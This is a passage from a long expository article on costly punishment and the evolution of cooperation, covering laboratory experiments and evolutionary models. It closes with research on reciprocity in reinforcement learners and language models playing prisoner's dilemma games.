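Punishment may fail in these conditions because free riders are still punished after they start contributing. If high and low contributors are equally likely to be punished, the threat gives nobody a reason to contribute more. Consistent with this, low contributors responded less to being punished in cities with more antisocial punishment.

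Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment. Players did not know who had punished them, but a free rider could guess that the high contributors had. Across all the cities together, students who had received more punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next, although the effect was clear in only seven individual cities. Herrmann et al. also suggest that some players wanted to get ahead of others, resented people who made them look selfish, or disliked anyone who behaved differently from the group.

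Antisocial punishment was more severe in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging. This could mean that trustworthy courts discourage private revenge, or that the same attitudes shape both courts and students. A comparison of only 16 groups of students cannot establish which explanation is right, but it does show that the large gains in Zurich and Boston depended on players mostly punishing free riders.

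### Paying people to punish

Players may also distrust punishment if the punisher profits from it. Alam and Rai tested this online with American participants in a game of third-party punishment, in which the selfish act does not harm the punisher. One player, the dictator, receives $20 and either keeps it all or splits it equally with a second player. A third player can then take $5 or $10 from the dictator, and nobody receives the money. Some third players earned a bonus for punishing. Dictators knew about the bonus but not its size.

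In the first experiment, 950 dictators each played once. The share who gave money was 58 per cent with no punisher, 59 per cent with an unpaid punisher and 49 per cent with a paid one. The size of the possible penalty made no significant difference. Across the first four experiments, with 3,099 dictators in total, Alam and Rai estimated that the odds of a given dictator sharing were about one fifth as high with a paid punisher as with an unpaid one.

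The second experiment, with 668 participants and 12 rounds, compared what paid and unpaid punishers did. Paid punishers penalised 72 per cent of selfish choices, and unpaid punishers 51 per cent. But paid punishers also penalised 23 per cent of the dictators who had shared, compared with 8 per cent for unpaid punishers. Keeping the money therefore raised a dictator's risk of punishment by 49 percentage points with paid punishers and by 43 with unpaid ones, so paid punishers gave dictators slightly more incentive to share. Dictators nevertheless shared less when punishers were paid, and did so from the first round, before any of these punishers had acted.

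This distrust persisted with experience. In a third experiment, a computer punished every selfish choice and never punished sharing. Over eight rounds, dictators shared more with both kinds of punisher, but the gap between the two remained. The gap disappeared in a fourth experiment, where punishers could punish only dictators who had kept everything. Alam and Rai conclude that payment makes people unsure whether fair behaviour will protect them and whether others expect fairness.

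The penalties were too small to test whether strong incentives could overcome this. A dictator who kept the $20 and lost $10 still had as much as one who shared and escaped punishment, so punishment could never make sharing more profitable than keeping the money. The experiments therefore mainly measure how punishers affect people's willingness to share when it does not pay. Alam and Rai found the same basic effect in a public goods game.

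People did not foresee the effect. When 399 participants in the second player's position chose between a paid punisher, an unpaid punisher and no punisher, the most common choice was a paid punisher, at 42.5 per cent. Those who picked a paid punisher with the larger penalty could expect $4.73, compared with $5.84 with no punisher.

### Punishment that needs several people

A single punisher often cannot make cheating unprofitable. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, studied this problem in groups of ten students. In each round, students could contribute up to 50 cents to a fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. If everyone gave 50 cents, each student gained 50 cents. If one student gave nothing and the rest gave 50 cents, the free rider gained 90 cents and the others gained 40 cents each.

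Students also decided in each round whether to join in punishing, and each one who did added 10 cents to the fine for anyone who had contributed too little. A free rider facing *k* punishers therefore earned 40 − 10*k* cents more than by contributing. Four punishers eliminated the gain, and with five, the free rider lost 10 cents.

After ten rounds, a new group took over. In one experiment the old group left written advice for the new one, and in another some of its members came back to play again. Students could also send anonymous messages to their group. Baum and Richerson varied what it cost to join in punishing and watched whether punishing became established over successive groups.

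| Cost of joining in | Average number of punishers in the last three groups of each series |
|---|---|
| **Free** | 8.2 |
| **1 cent** | 4.2 |
| **2 cents** | 1.0 |
| **5 cents** | 2.6 |

In all four series where punishing cost 1 cent, the number of punishers fell to a low level and then climbed to about four, close to the number needed to make free riding pointless. Baum and Richerson suggest that groups may have had to experience free riding before they saw the need to punish it. Advice to punish had no effect on newcomers when one experienced student gave it, but when at least two did, the share who punished rose from 14 to 38 per cent.

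Free punishment did not always leave the group better off. So many students punished that the fines noticeably reduced the group's total earnings, and groups in some of the 1-cent series earned more. Contributions were also high in many groups where few people punished, possibly because students could talk to one another. The experiment is therefore better evidence about when people will coordinate punishment than about how much cooperation depends on it.

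It also shows how sensitive such coordination is to cost. Each free rider cost every other member 10 cents, so preventing even one saved each of them far more than the 1 or 2 cents a punisher paid. But a student who contributed and left the punishing to others got the same protection without paying for it. Such a player is called a second-order free rider, and most students chose this role when punishing cost 2 cents a round.

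## How costly punishment could evolve, and what it can enforce

If people copy whoever earns the most, second-order free riders should gradually replace punishers, and cheats should return once too few punishers are left. Punishment also has trouble getting started, because the first punishers have to punish almost everybody.

A game in *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) shows both problems. Each of five players can contribute 1 unit to a project, which triples the contributions and divides the total equally among all five. Each punisher then gives up 0.3 units for every free rider in the group, and each free rider loses 1 unit for every punisher. The table gives the resulting payoffs.

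| Group | Each punisher | Each second-order free rider | Each free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5 free riders** | – | – | 0 |
| **1 punisher, 4 free riders** | −1.6 | – | −0.4 |
| **4 punishers, 1 free rider** | 1.1 | – | −1.6 |
| **4 punishers, 1 second-order free rider** | 2 | 2 | – |
| **3 punishers, 1 second-order free rider, 1 free rider** | 1.1 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| **4 second-order free riders, 1 free rider** | – | 1.4 | 2.4 |

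A lone punisher in a large population of free riders gets −1.6, while nearly all the free riders are in groups without a punisher and get 0, so nobody copies the punisher. A lone free rider among punishers does just as badly, so free riders can't spread once punishment is common. But second-order free riders can still replace the punishers. They get the same as punishers when nobody free rides, so their numbers can drift upwards, and they get 0.3 more whenever a free rider appears. Once they have replaced the punishers, a free rider gets 2.4 and a second-order free rider gets 1.4.

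### Punishing people who do not punish

One remedy is to punish second-order free riders too. If the three punishers in the fifth row did this, the second-order free rider's payoff would fall from 1.4 to −1.6, and each punisher's would fall from 1.1 to 0.8. But a player who punished only the free rider would avoid the 0.3 loss, so somebody would have to punish that player as well, and so on. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) deals with this regress by having punishers treat every failure to punish as an offence, at whatever level it occurs.

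Higher-order punishment works in theory, but it is doubtful that people use it. Sigmund notes that experiments had found no evidence of it. If everyone contributes, nobody can tell who would have punished a cheat, so second-order free riders go unnoticed and can still spread by chance. Higher-order punishment also does not help a lone punisher among free riders.

### Copying the majority

Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, add a second reason for copying. People in their model imitate successful individuals, but they also have some tendency to do what most others do. If a share p of the population follows a practice, the share changes at each step by

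p(1 − p)[(1 − α)D + α(2p − 1)].

Here D is the payoff advantage of following the practice, scaled between −1 and 1, and α is the strength of conformity. When almost everyone contributes and nobody punishes, D is −1, so conformity can protect contributing only if α is above 1/2. Henrich and Boyd rule out conformity this strong as unrealistic, because it would prevent any new practice from spreading, however useful.

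Punishing is much easier to protect than contributing, because it costs little when cheating is rare. Suppose that each member of a group of ten fails to contribute by mistake in 2 per cent of rounds. There are then 0.2 offences a round, and at 0.3 each a second-order free rider saves only 0.06. The conformity needed to keep punishment common is roughly

α > error rate × (cost of punishing ÷ cost of being punished),

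or 0.006 in this example. Punishing non-punishers costs even less, since it takes one mistake by a contributor and another by a punisher to create an occasion for it. Each further level multiplies the required α by the group size times the error rate, here 0.2. However weak conformity is, it therefore secures punishment at some level. That makes it expensive not to punish at the level below, and so on down to contributing itself.

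The argument holds only if mistakes are rarer than one per group per round. In a group of 100 with the same error rate, the multiplier is 2, and each further level requires more conformity than the last. A more basic limitation is that conformity preserves whatever behavior is already common, including universal free riding. It therefore helps explain how punishment survives but makes it harder to explain how punishment began.

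### Competition between groups

If some groups have settled on punishment and others on free riding, the punishing groups are richer. Henrich and Boyd suggest that these groups might grow faster, win wars or attract imitators from neighbouring groups. In 2003, Boyd, Richerson, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles built a model in which competition between groups favours those with fewer free riders.

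Competition between groups has to outweigh the advantage that selfish members have inside each group. In a group of ten where nobody punishes, a member gains 0.7 by no longer contributing, because the project returns only 0.3 of each unit to its giver. At the error rate above, a punisher who no longer punishes gains only 0.06. Competition between groups can therefore preserve punishment, and with it cooperation, in conditions where it could not preserve cooperation without punishment.

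Large groups and migration limit this process because both reduce the differences between groups. If half of a population are punishers and groups form at random, one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of punishers, compared with about one in a million groups of 20. Migration then makes groups more alike. If outsiders replace 1 per cent of a group each generation, half of the original lines remain after 69 generations, but if they replace 5 per cent, it takes only 14 generations to fall to half.

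Henrich and Boyd think people move between groups too much for genetic differences between groups to last. Their explanation relies instead on cultural differences, which conformity can maintain because newcomers adopt local habits. Sigmund accepts that conflict between groups probably shaped courage and comradeship, but finds it a less convincing explanation for the concern for fairness people show in economic experiments.

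### Staying out

Hauert and colleagues, developing an idea of James Fowler's, let players opt out. A nonparticipant earns a fixed 1 unit, more than the 0 that free riders earn among themselves but less than the 2 that contributors earn together. The population has 100 members, who tend to copy higher earners and occasionally switch to another strategy at random. The table shows how much of the time each strategy dominates when these random switches are very rare.

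| Version of the game | Punishers | Contributors who do not punish | Free riders | Nonparticipants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compulsory, with punishment** | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| **Optional, without punishment** | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| **Optional, with punishment of free riders** | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| **Optional, with punishment of nonparticipants too** | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

Without punishment, the population cycles. Free riders replace contributors, and nonparticipants replace free riders. When most people stay out, the few who join form very small groups. In a pair, a contributor gets back 1.5 units for each unit contributed, so contributors spread again.

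Punishers can enter this cycle when nearly everyone is a nonparticipant, because there are then no free riders to punish at their own expense. A single punisher then has a 7 per cent chance of taking over the population, the same as a contributor who does not punish. Free riders quickly displace ordinary contributors but cannot invade punishers. Only second-order free riders can invade punishers, and each has a 1 per cent chance of taking over, the same as it would have by chance alone.

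If punishers also penalise nonparticipants, a lone punisher again has almost everyone to punish, and its chance of taking over drops from 7 to 0.5 per cent. Punishing second-order free riders makes little difference, because they, free riders and punishers are seldom all present at once.

The model explains how punishment could begin, which conformity and group competition do not, but only for joint projects that meet three conditions. First, people who stay out must forgo the benefits. A villager can skip a hunt and eat none of the meat, but a defensive wall protects everyone in the village, and Hauert and colleagues give the climate as another case where nobody can opt out. Second, staying out must be better than joining a group of free riders, which it is not if free riders can tend their own gardens while they wait for a share. Third, two contributors must be able to do as well per head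 as a large group. Irrigation systems and wars, for which the origin of punishment most needs explaining, do not meet this condition because they need many people from the start.

### Reputation and coordinated punishment

Punishers may benefit if others know that they punish. Sigmund describes a model in which players occasionally free ride when they learn that the rest of their group does not punish. In the five-player game, if the other four each fail to contribute by mistake in 2 per cent of rounds, a second-order free rider saves 0.024 a round by not punishing them. Each withheld contribution lowers every other player's payoff by 0.6. A player known not to punish therefore loses more than it saves if that reputation leads to more than one extra withheld contribution in 25 rounds.

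This makes punishment an investment rather than altruism in the strict sense. It requires players to know one another's records, and it does not help the first punishers, who have no contributions to protect.

Punishers could avoid the worst losses by punishing only when others join in. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) point out that people often punish free riders together when this is worthwhile, whereas earlier models had each punisher act independently. Suppose that a punisher in the five-player game doesn't contribute until it sees a sign that others will join in. If the other four players are free riders, it now gets 0, as they do, instead of −1.6. It can wait without losing anything until it lands in a group with enough others like it. However, if signalling doesn't lower a player's payoff, the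 player can promise to punish and then leave it to the others, so either signalling has to lower the payoff or the group has to notice broken promises.

Punishers can also spend less by choosing where to punish severely. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, simulated players on a grid who belonged to several overlapping groups with their neighbours. Some punishers doubled both the fine and their own spending in groups where at least half the members contributed. This eliminated free riders at fines about 15 per cent lower than uniform punishment required. The punishers wasted less on areas full of free riders and spent more at the edges of cooperative clusters, where a cooperator was likely to replace a defeated free rider. But when contributions were multiplied by 2.5 and the basic cost of punishing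 rose above about 0.7, free riders still won.

### Punishment through a common fund

People can pay in advance into a fund that punishes free riders, as they pay for a police force, instead of punishing free riders themselves. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares the two arrangements. In its main example, a player contributes 1 unit to a joint project, which triples it and divides it among the other four players. Each supporter of the fund also pays 0.7 before the game starts, which adds 0.7 to every free rider's fine.

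The fund is expensive because its supporters pay even if nobody cheats. When all five players support it, they earn 1.3 each, while five players who punish individually earn 2 each if everyone contributes. But the fund reveals second-order free riders, who contribute to the project but not to the fund, before anyone cheats. If the fund also fines these players, one who skips the payment in a group with four supporters saves 0.7 but loses 2.8.

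Sigmund and colleagues modelled players who always copy higher earners and rarely experiment. If the fund fines second-order free riders, its supporters take over the whole population, even when they compete with individual punishers. If it does not, individual punishers make up about 95 per cent of a population of 100 in the long run. Imitation thus leads players to adopt the fund with these fines, even though it pays 35 per cent less than individual punishment, because second-order free riders cannot undermine it. Both arrangements depend on players being able to stay out of the game, and free riders take over if it is compulsory. The model also leaves out who controls the fund.

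### When anyone can punish

Most of these models allow contributors to punish free riders but do not allow free riders to retaliate. If a free rider in the five-player game could also spend 0.3 to take 1 from each person who punished it, punishing that free rider would cost each punisher 1.3 instead of 0.3. Second-order free riders would avoid both costs, so their advantage over punishers would be more than four times as large. A free rider who cares only about money would not retaliate in a game's final stage, but a contributor who cares only about money would not punish in the first place. If a model assumes that contributors want to punish, it should therefore include a reason why free riders would not want to retaliate.

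Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, removed this restriction. Players could contribute, free ride or stay out, and could punish any combination of the three types, which gives 24 strategies. Across 100,000 randomly chosen sets of payoffs, contributors averaged 34 per cent of the population without punishment, and 87 per cent when only contributors could punish and only free riders could be punished. With all 24 strategies available, the average was 34 per cent again.

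Punishment no longer helped contributors because it protected all other players equally well. Nonparticipants who punish contributors keep contributors from replacing them, just as contributors who punish free riders keep free riders out. The population returned to the earlier cycle, with about 40 per cent of players punishing contributors and 41 per cent punishing free riders. Cooperation was most common where contributions were highly productive and punishment was too weak to protect anyone.

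Much of the antisocial punishment in this model comes from nonparticipants, who avoid the joint project and then pay to hurt the people in it, which Rand and Nowak admit may seem strange. Julián García and Arne Traulsen showed in 2012 that selection again favours cooperation if free riders can punish contributors but nonparticipants cannot. The result therefore depends on letting nonparticipants punish, an assumption that fits some situations badly. It still undermines the claim that punishment favours cooperation in general, because the earlier models reached that conclusion by allowing only the punishment of free riders. The claim also fails when everyone must take part, since free riders who punish contributors were always the most common type in Rand and Nowak's compulsory game.

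*Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) presents a later model in which players can pay into a fund that punishes free riders, a fund that punishes contributors, both or neither. When players could not see which funds existed, the fund that punishes contributors reduced cooperation, but only by about 6 per cent. When they could see the funds and adjust their behaviour, cooperation survived, even with all 65 possible strategies available.

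It survived through a stable mixture of supporters and opportunists. Supporters pay 0.7 for a fund against free riders, and opportunists contribute to the project only if somebody has set up such a fund. One supporter is enough to establish it. A supporter always earns 2 − 0.7 = 1.3, whereas an opportunist earns 2 if at least one of the other four players is a supporter and 0 otherwise. If opportunists are a share x of the population, the two types earn the same when

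2(1 − x⁴) = 1.3,

which gives x = 0.77. Fewer than a quarter of the players support the fund, yet 73 per cent of groups have one and cooperate. Second-order free riding does not destroy cooperation here, because opportunists who become too common find themselves in groups with no fund and earn nothing. This depends on a single supporter being able to pay for the whole institution.

### Enforcing harmful norms

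Boyd and Richerson's title says that punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "(or anything else)". Henrich and Boyd's equations show why. Leaving mistakes aside, a contributor in a group of N punishers does better than a free rider by

N × fine − cost of contributing.

The group benefit of a contribution does not affect whether punishment can enforce it, because contributors and free riders receive the same share of that benefit. Ten punishers who each impose a fine of 1 can enforce any practice that costs a person less than 10, whether it feeds the group or requires everyone to burn part of the harvest. Competition between groups may eventually remove the wasteful practice, but only if better-off groups are nearby to copy or lose to.

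The folk theorem, a result about indefinitely repeated games, supports the same point for players who reason about their own interests. If players are patient enough and can see what everyone has done, almost any average payoffs achievable in the game can result from an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. The only other condition is that each player must get more than it could secure if all the others tried to keep its payoff as low as possible. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, a player can always secure 1 per round by defecting. Two players could therefore settle on cooperating in every round and earning 3 each, or on cooperating in one round out of ten and averaging 1.2 each. In either case, each player threatens to defect forever if the other departs from the pattern.

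Costly punishment lowers the payoff a player can guarantee itself. In the five-player game, a free rider gets at least 0 without punishment, but if the other four players can fine it, they can push its payoff down to −4. Players can then sustain outcomes worse than universal free riding. Sufficiently patient players could already sustain full cooperation without punishment, so for them punishment adds bad equilibria and no better ones. The argument is weaker for large groups, short relationships or players who make mistakes, where cooperation may be impossible without a way to single out free riders.

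In an extreme example, 100 prisoners each have a dial that runs from 30 to 100. The temperature in the prison, in degrees Celsius, is the average of the dials, and every prisoner wants it as low as possible. Yet they follow a rule to set their dials to 99. If anyone chooses a lower number than the rule requires, everyone must choose 100 in the next round, after which the rule returns to 99.

A prisoner who turns the dial down to 30 lowers the temperature for one round from 99 to 98.31, a gain of 0.69 degrees, but the next round is then at 100 instead of 99, a loss of 1 degree. Refusing to join in the punishment does not help, because choosing 30 in that round gains 0.7 degrees but causes another round at 100. If the chance of a further round is above 0.7, no prisoner can gain by disobeying alone, so they all stay at 99 degrees even though they could have had 30.

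An equilibrium requires only that no prisoner can gain by defecting alone. If two prisoners keep their dials at 30 whatever the others do, the temperature is at most 98.6, and both are better off than under the rule. If the rule instead required 65 degrees, with the same punishment, at least 51 prisoners would have to hold out together to gain. The example also assumes that everyone already expects the rule and its punishment. The folk theorem shows that such expectations would sustain themselves, but not how prisoners would come to hold them or that they are likely to.

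### Why a norm persists and whether it is good

People obey a rule that makes them contribute to a project worth three times its cost for the same reason they obey a rule that keeps a prison at 99 degrees, which is that each person would be worse off disobeying alone. Judging either rule requires comparing what people get under it with what they could get under another, including what they spend on punishment. The contribution rule gives each of five players a payoff of 2 instead of 0, while the prison rule leaves everyone 69 degrees hotter than necessary.

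The fact that a group's members punish those who abandon a practice therefore does not show that the practice benefits the group. Rand and Nowak conclude that punishment mainly preserves the status quo, and students in Athens and Muscat punished high contributors even though free riding did not benefit their groups. A practice's persistence is some evidence of benefit if many groups have competed and the successful ones have been copied, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much competition there was. A norm can also be good without being stable. Five players who always contribute and never punish earn 2 each, the most that a group can share equally, but a single free rider can make their cooperation collapse.

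## Reciprocity in learning programs and language models

Costly punishment is mainly a way to sustain cooperation in groups. Two AI agents that deal with each other directly could instead reciprocate, as tit-for-tat does. This requires each agent to recognise its partner, remember what the partner did last time, and expect to meet the partner again. A tournament's rules guarantee all three conditions, but an AI agent that shops or negotiates for a user may lack one or more of them.

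Memory is the easiest to provide, although a language model retains nothing from one call to the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a model plus a harness, the code that writes the model's prompts, calls its tools and manages its stored state. The agent remembers a partner only if the harness keeps a record and puts it in the prompt.

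A tit-for-tat agent can safely lose its record of a partner occasionally, even if it then cooperates as it would with a stranger. To a would-be cheat, a lost record is the same as a defection forgiven by generous tit-for-tat, because neither leads to retaliation. The limit on safe forgiveness, 26 per cent with the usual payoffs and w = 0.9, therefore applies to lost records too.

Recognizing a partner is harder, because one that can return under a new name escapes retaliation however good the agent's memory is. A partner may also keep its name but behave quite differently because its operator has replaced the model behind it.

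Some agents interact constantly without recognising one another. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of many AI assistants sharing an online service that slows down when they make too many requests. An assistant notices the slowdown but can't tell which of the others caused it, so it doesn't know which one to retaliate against. Similarly, programs competing to collect training data have already taken some small code-hosting websites offline by making too many requests. A company's purchasing agent that orders from the same supplier's agent every week can reciprocate much more easily, as long as both keep records.

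Most experiments supply the conditions for reciprocity that a model would otherwise lack. In the prompt, researchers tell the model that it will play the same partner for, say, ten rounds, and list every earlier move. The results therefore describe what AI agents do when reciprocity is possible, but provide little evidence of how often it is possible in practice.

### Why independent learners defect

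Many artificial agents learn to play by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries moves and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. In the simplest arrangement, two programs learn separately and each treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that such learners often end up in mutual defection.

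A very long donation game in which help costs 1 and is worth 3 shows why. Suppose that player B helps with probability x whatever A does. Player A helps with probability p after B has helped and with probability q after B has refused. Their average payoffs per round are

A: 3x − [px + q(1 − x)]

B: 3[px + q(1 − x)] − x.

Let all three probabilities start at 0.5. A treats x as fixed, so lowering either p or q raises its payoff, and it learns to help less. B's payoff changes with x at a rate of 3(p − q) − 1. This rate is −1 when p and q are equal, so B learns to help less too, and eventually neither helps at all. B would learn to help more if p exceeded q by more than 1/3. But A's learning rule does not reward it for creating that gap, because the benefit arrives only after B has changed its behaviour.

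### Learning to influence another learner

Opponent-shaping methods let a program account for how its play affects what the other player learns. The best known is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. Before a LOLA player changes its strategy, it predicts the other player's next learning step and calculates its own payoff after that step.

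Suppose that A uses LOLA and that B changes x by 0.2 times the rate above. With p and q both at 0.5, B is about to lower x from 0.5 to 0.3. If A raises p slightly, it loses 0.3 per unit of increase by helping more, but it gains 1.8 per unit because B then cuts its own help by less. If A raises q, it loses 0.7 per unit by helping more and another 1.8 because B has less reason to help. A therefore raises p and lowers q, which moves it towards tit-for-tat, where p is 1 and q is 0. Once p exceeds q by more than 1/3, B begins learning to help. According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), tit-for-tat also emerged when LOLA players learned against each other.

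LOLA has to assume a particular learning rule for its opponent. If both players use LOLA, each wrongly models the other as an independent learner. LOLA also looks only a short way ahead. M-FOS, a method from 2022, avoids both limitations by treating the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game, but it needs one player to learn quickly and the other slowly.

A more recent successor, Advantage Alignment, builds something like reciprocity into the learning rule. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), the method adds a term to a move's "advantage", which is how much better the move turns out than the player expected. The term multiplies the player's own past advantages by the advantage that the current move gives the other player. A program therefore learns to make moves that help the other player when it has done better than expected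 so far, and moves that hurt the other player when it has done worse.

The method works with more than two players, but the added term does not record who caused a bad result. After one player cheats, the term favours moves that hurt all the other players, not only the cheater. The same lack of precision weakens retaliation in public goods games.

Weis and colleagues at Google obtained cooperation without a special learning rule. Their learners were small networks that could read every earlier move in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each learner played half its matches against another learner and half against simple programs. The researchers randomly chose each program's probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. The learners were not told which kind of partner they faced. They came to cooperate with one another under two learning algorithms. When the researchers removed the simple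 programs, the learners ended up defecting against each other.

Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in stages. A learner trained only against the simple programs learned to work out its partner's strategy during a match and adapt to it. When they froze that learner and trained a new one against it, the new one learned to exploit this adaptability to extort it. When they trained two of these extortioners against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated most of the time.

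Telling the learners their partner's type also led to mutual defection. A learner that knows its partner's type from the start has no need to adapt during the match, so the partner can't influence it. This is consistent with the need for recognition, since the learners always knew that they had the same partner from one round to the next.

Weis and colleagues suggest that language models could learn cooperation in this way, because they also adapt to what they read and their training is varied. That is an extrapolation from small networks playing a single two-player game. The experiments on language models below mostly test models as released, without training them on the game, so they do not establish whether the suggestion is right.

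### Language models that choose each move

The most direct way to test a language model is to describe the game and ask for a move every round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers this way. The models played 38 games. Ten of these tested cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Most games lasted ten rounds. The prompt gave the number of rounds and all earlier moves, and labelled the options with arbitrary letters so that words like "defect" would not sway the model.

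Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated, in per cent.

| Model | Overall | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
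| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | under 2.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro clearly reciprocated, while GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless of its partner. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a partner defected (22.2 per cent of the time) than after a partner cooperated (14.3 per cent), which gave its partners a reason to defect.

Affonso compares Claude Opus 4.6 to tit-for-tat and argues that the model's occasional forgiveness prevents permanent retaliation. But the model forgives only 4.5 per cent of defections, far below the one in three that generous tit-for-tat forgives with the usual payoffs. If a slip sets two copies of the model alternating between cooperation and defection, and the rates in the table apply in every round, the player about to retaliate forgives 4.5 per cent of the time, while the player about to cooperate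 defects 7.2 per cent of the time. The pair is therefore more likely to fall into mutual defection than to recover. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 was even less forgiving and never cooperated again after a single defection.

Affonso classifies the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders and compares them to grim trigger. These rates are weak evidence for that, because they do not isolate how the models acted after a defecting partner resumed cooperating.

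The last round gives some evidence about whether a model's cooperation depends on expecting further rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54 per cent of games in each of the first nine rounds and in none in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in most of its final rounds, whereas people typically do so 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Claude's written reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit, which suggests that it valued cooperation for its own sake, but Affonso notes that it may not have applied backward induction.

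The overall rates are not strictly comparable. The nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, faced only fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and unconditional defection, with one trial of each combination. The other 16, mostly smaller models, also played one another. A reciprocator cooperates more when its partners do, so some of the differences between models may come from their partners. This might explain part of the gap between Anthropic's small Haiku models, at 39 to 40 per cent, and its larger models, at 69 to 72 per cent. Affonso takes that gap as a sign that cooperation increases with capability. Differences in partners can't explain why GPT-5 Nano defected 98 per cent of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

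Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether the expectation of meeting again affects cooperation. In earlier experiments, people had cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing partners. Most of the five models tested cooperated at about the same rate in both versions, or more often with changing partners. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions, while Microsoft's Phi-mini cooperated 28 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 50 per cent with changing ones. This is weak evidence about current AI agents, because the models were small and old, and the prompt told them to act like a person with limited ability to work out the best strategy.

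### How much the wording matters

If a model's cooperation reflected a stable strategy, changing the units of the payoffs would not affect it. A game with payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0 should be played the same way as one with 5, 3, 1 and 0. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this by multiplying every payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Five models each played against copies of themselves in five languages, for 10,000 games in total.

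| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest cooperation at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 37% | 45% |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 40% | 49% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 68% | 87% |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 44% | 68% |
| **Grok 4.20** | 27% | 91% |

The scale affected all five models, though not in the same direction. Grok 4.20 cooperated more than any other model at the scale where it cooperated most, and less than any other at the scale where it cooperated least. A ranking of these models from a single set of payoffs would therefore depend heavily on which payoffs the researchers chose.

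Han and colleagues found equally strange effects when they told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish than if told they were cooperative. Qwen and Grok did so at every payoff scale. The payoffs were penalties to minimise, like prison sentences, so some models may have misread which option was cooperative. Han and colleagues checked their scoring for errors, but this does not show that the models interpreted the game correctly.

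Han and colleagues also urge caution about calling a model a tit-for-tat player. They matched each ten-round record to the closest of four textbook strategies, but about 95 per cent of the records they labelled tit-for-tat did not exactly fit that strategy or any of the other three. In general, a model's next move depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's, which is the reverse of what tit-for-tat requires.

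### Language models that write a whole strategy

Researchers can also ask a model to write a complete strategy in advance and then have a program follow it. This avoids a known weakness of move-by-move tests, in which models sometimes fail to notice simple patterns such as a partner copying their moves. It also lets a developer read the strategy before anyone uses it.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied this method, which Willis's group introduced in 2025, to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three kinds of prompt. The default prompt described the game in the language of game theory. The second disguised it as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation. The third asked the model to criticise and rewrite its default strategies. A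 model from the same company turned the strategies into code. The strategies then played one another in matches of 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs.

Zúñiga Bolívar then used the scores in a Moran process with 12 agents. Each agent had one of the three attitudes and drew a strategy of that kind at random for every match. Each run continued until all 12 agents had the same attitude, and there were 500 runs for each model, prompt and starting mixture. In the noisy versions, every move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, so at least one move was reversed in 19 per cent of rounds.

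The table shows how often aggression took over, as a range across the three prompts. If attitude made no difference, aggression's takeover rate would equal its starting share.

| | Equal start, no noise | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority, no noise | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting share of aggression** | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2–23% | 24–29% | 12–59% | 60–64% |
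| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2–24% | 20–40% | 24–65% | 61–77% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14–27% | 31–36% | 36–62% | 63–70% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2–12% | 14–31% | 22–46% | 52–66% |

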